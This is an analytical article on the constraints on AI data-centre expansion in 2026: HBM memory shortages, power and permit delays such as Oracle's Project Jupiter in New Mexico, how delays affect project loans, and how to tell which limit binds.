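SK hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM, announced in October 2026 that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that the company had long-term agreements with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. Customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Some customers were using stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve to spread the supply over more chips.

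SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, partly because new factories take so long to build. The company benefits when customers believe supplies are short, but it also reported an operating profit of 80% of revenue, which would be hard to sustain if buyers had alternatives. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and equipment, but even a fully funded line takes years to add much memory.

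Chip suppliers' caution about investing also adds to the shortage. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and failed to keep it about 80% full. That may be an exaggeration, but it explains why a chipmaker would not build on a lab's forecast alone. In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. Advance payments and long contracts could persuade suppliers to build more, but most of the added capacity would arrive in 2029 or later.

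### Power, permits and local opposition

A data centre also needs electricity and permission to build. EnterpriseAM reported that the research firm RegLayer had counted at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. More than 1,000 American communities took steps to restrict AI infrastructure that year. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned US capacity credible.

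RegLayer calls its count conservative, but the count alone does not show how much capacity was lost or why. Some developers may have withdrawn because they could not raise money. Bernstein's low figure may also partly reflect speculative proposals that would have failed anyway.

EnterpriseAM reports that utility regulators have begun to withhold grid connections from projects that do not supply their own power. A developer can build a gas plant on the site, but may then need a pipeline and an air-quality permit.

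Australia has similar problems, even far from its cities. Energy North planned a 1 GW data centre on a remote cattle ranch, with first power in June 2028. It dropped that date after the environmental regulator suspended its own deadline for a ruling, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Australian outback data centre pulls timeline*. The developer NextDC delayed a project a quarter of that size in Melbourne over concerns about energy supply, and Goodman withdrew a smaller one in Sydney after residents objected. Energy North's founder is paying for the early work, and the company expects to finance later phases as approvals arrive. When funding depends on approvals in this way, a permit delay may look like a lack of finance.

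### Oracle's project in New Mexico

Missing permits became a problem for lenders at Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in southern New Mexico. The investment firm Blue Owl is developing the site for Oracle, which will use it to supply computing to OpenAI. The campus is designed for 2.45 GW and could cost as much as $165 billion, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). About 20 banks lent $18 billion in late 2025 to fund the start of construction.

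The campus was supposed to generate its own electricity from natural gas. The State Land Office rejected an application to run a gas pipeline to the site, according to Boursorama's *La dette de 18 milliards de dollars d'Oracle*, and the pipeline's expected completion slipped by about six months, to February 2027. Oracle also switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, but these still needed an air-quality permit. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings, and the official in charge of the hearing withdrew after environmental groups objected to him. The court let the proceedings resume in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*.

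By 18 September, banks were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*. Six days later, the press reported that Oracle had sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, a formal warning that events outside its control might keep it from meeting the contract on time. HSBC then sold about $300 million of the debt at around 85 cents, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. It lost about $45 million on the sale, before any fees it had earned.

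Permits were one problem, but banks had also been unable to resell much of the debt because investors were worried about Oracle's own borrowing. Oracle's credit rating was only one step above junk. In an interview for KRWG's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (2026), a Dr. Erickson named three causes: too many data centre loans on the market, doubts about Oracle, and New Mexico's permits and politics.

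The second and third causes make each other worse. A source told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for securing the site's power and paying the debt costs, and that it cannot end the lease (CNA, *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*). A delay therefore adds to Oracle's costs when lenders are already worried about its finances. If Oracle had to pay 7% interest on the full $18 billion, a six-month delay would cost it about $630 million, with no revenue from working computers to offset it.

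Blue Owl loses much less. The notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower rent, and at that rent Blue Owl earns 9% on its roughly $3 billion investment instead of about 11%. Six months at the lower return would reduce Blue Owl's income by about $30 million, and Oracle would still owe the higher rent for its full term afterwards.

Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that there were finished buildings on the site in November but no power for them. Ashraf reports in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that work on the data centre can continue without the air permit, but work on the power plant cannot. The company building the power plant gave up its right to a decision by 23 November because regulators might otherwise have rejected its application. The company and the state also asked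 to postpone the December hearing, so a decision is unlikely before 2027, and a larger loan would not have solved this problem.

Building in New Mexico may soon become harder for other developers. The state's incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centre projects on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). When a few legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it had no chance. A moratorium would make lenders more reluctant to fund sites without permits, but could make sites that already have permits and power more valuable.

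### What a six-month delay does to a loan

Many developers receive no rent until they deliver the building. Suppose a developer has borrowed $1 billion at 7%. The finished building will bring in $100 million a year after running costs, and the loan is due three years after the planned opening. The table compares opening on time with opening six months late, leaving out the small interest saving from repaying part of the loan early.

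| | On time | Six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Rent before the loan falls due | $300m | $250m |
| Interest after the planned opening | $210m | $210m |
| Left to repay the loan | $90m | $40m |
| Debt to refinance | $910m | $960m |

The developer runs short of cash first. It owes $35 million in interest during the delay and has no rental income to pay it. If it has set aside $20 million for delays, it must raise the other $15 million from shareholders or new lenders, who can demand harsh terms because the building is unfinished.

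The delay also makes the loan harder to refinance. If lenders will then lend nine times the annual rent, or $900 million, the developer must find $60 million elsewhere instead of $10 million.

The loan's market price may fall further if the tenant can cancel after a long delay. Suppose lenders would recover 50 cents on the dollar without the tenant. If the chance of losing the tenant rises from 2% to 20%, the expected repayment falls from 99 cents to 90, even though the developer hasn't missed a payment.

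A delay costs even more if the chips have already arrived. If chip prices fall 20% a year, as Bank of America assumed for Anthropic's TPUs, racks worth $34.5 billion would lose more than $3 billion of value in six months. The instalments in Anthropic's June loan reduce this risk, but only if Broadcom delays delivering the racks when a building is late.

Delays also reduce how much the industry has to borrow in a given year. If a third of the projects planned for 2027 slip into 2028, much of their borrowing will slip too, but lenders will probably charge more for what they still finance in 2027.

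### How to tell which limit binds

Rental prices, unsold chips and empty buildings, considered together, are better evidence of the binding limit than high interest rates and late buildings. Those two are not enough to identify it, because each can cause the other.

| What is scarce | Rent for working chips | New chips | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or memory | High | Sold out | Some have power but no chips |
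| Power or permits | High | More wait in storage | Some are finished but have no power |
| Finance | High | Makers have unsold output | Sites with power and tenants cannot get loans |
| Demand for AI | Low | Makers have unsold output | Some have power but no tenants |

Industry-wide, the evidence from autumn 2026 best fits a memory shortage. SK hynix was sold out, and the price of renting chips at short notice had risen sharply since February. 董 reports that SK hynix's finance chief said cloud companies had more than doubled their secured electric power in a year, while he expected their investment to grow by just over 60% in 2027. If those companies can use the power when they need it, they may have room for more chips than they can buy.

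Power is clearly the immediate limit at Project Jupiter, but there is less evidence that unused chips are accumulating elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. This evidence covers only one company and predates most of the delays RegLayer counted.

Neoclouds are the companies most likely to be limited by financing. Nebius needs about $250 billion for a 5 GW expansion, and its chief executive said in September that it had financed "maybe 20%", EnterpriseAM reports. Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of roughly 500,000 planned. But a company can announce a plan long before it has the sites, power and chips. Nebius's shortfall of roughly $200 billion would be strong evidence of a financial limit only if it had those and customers, and still could not borrow.
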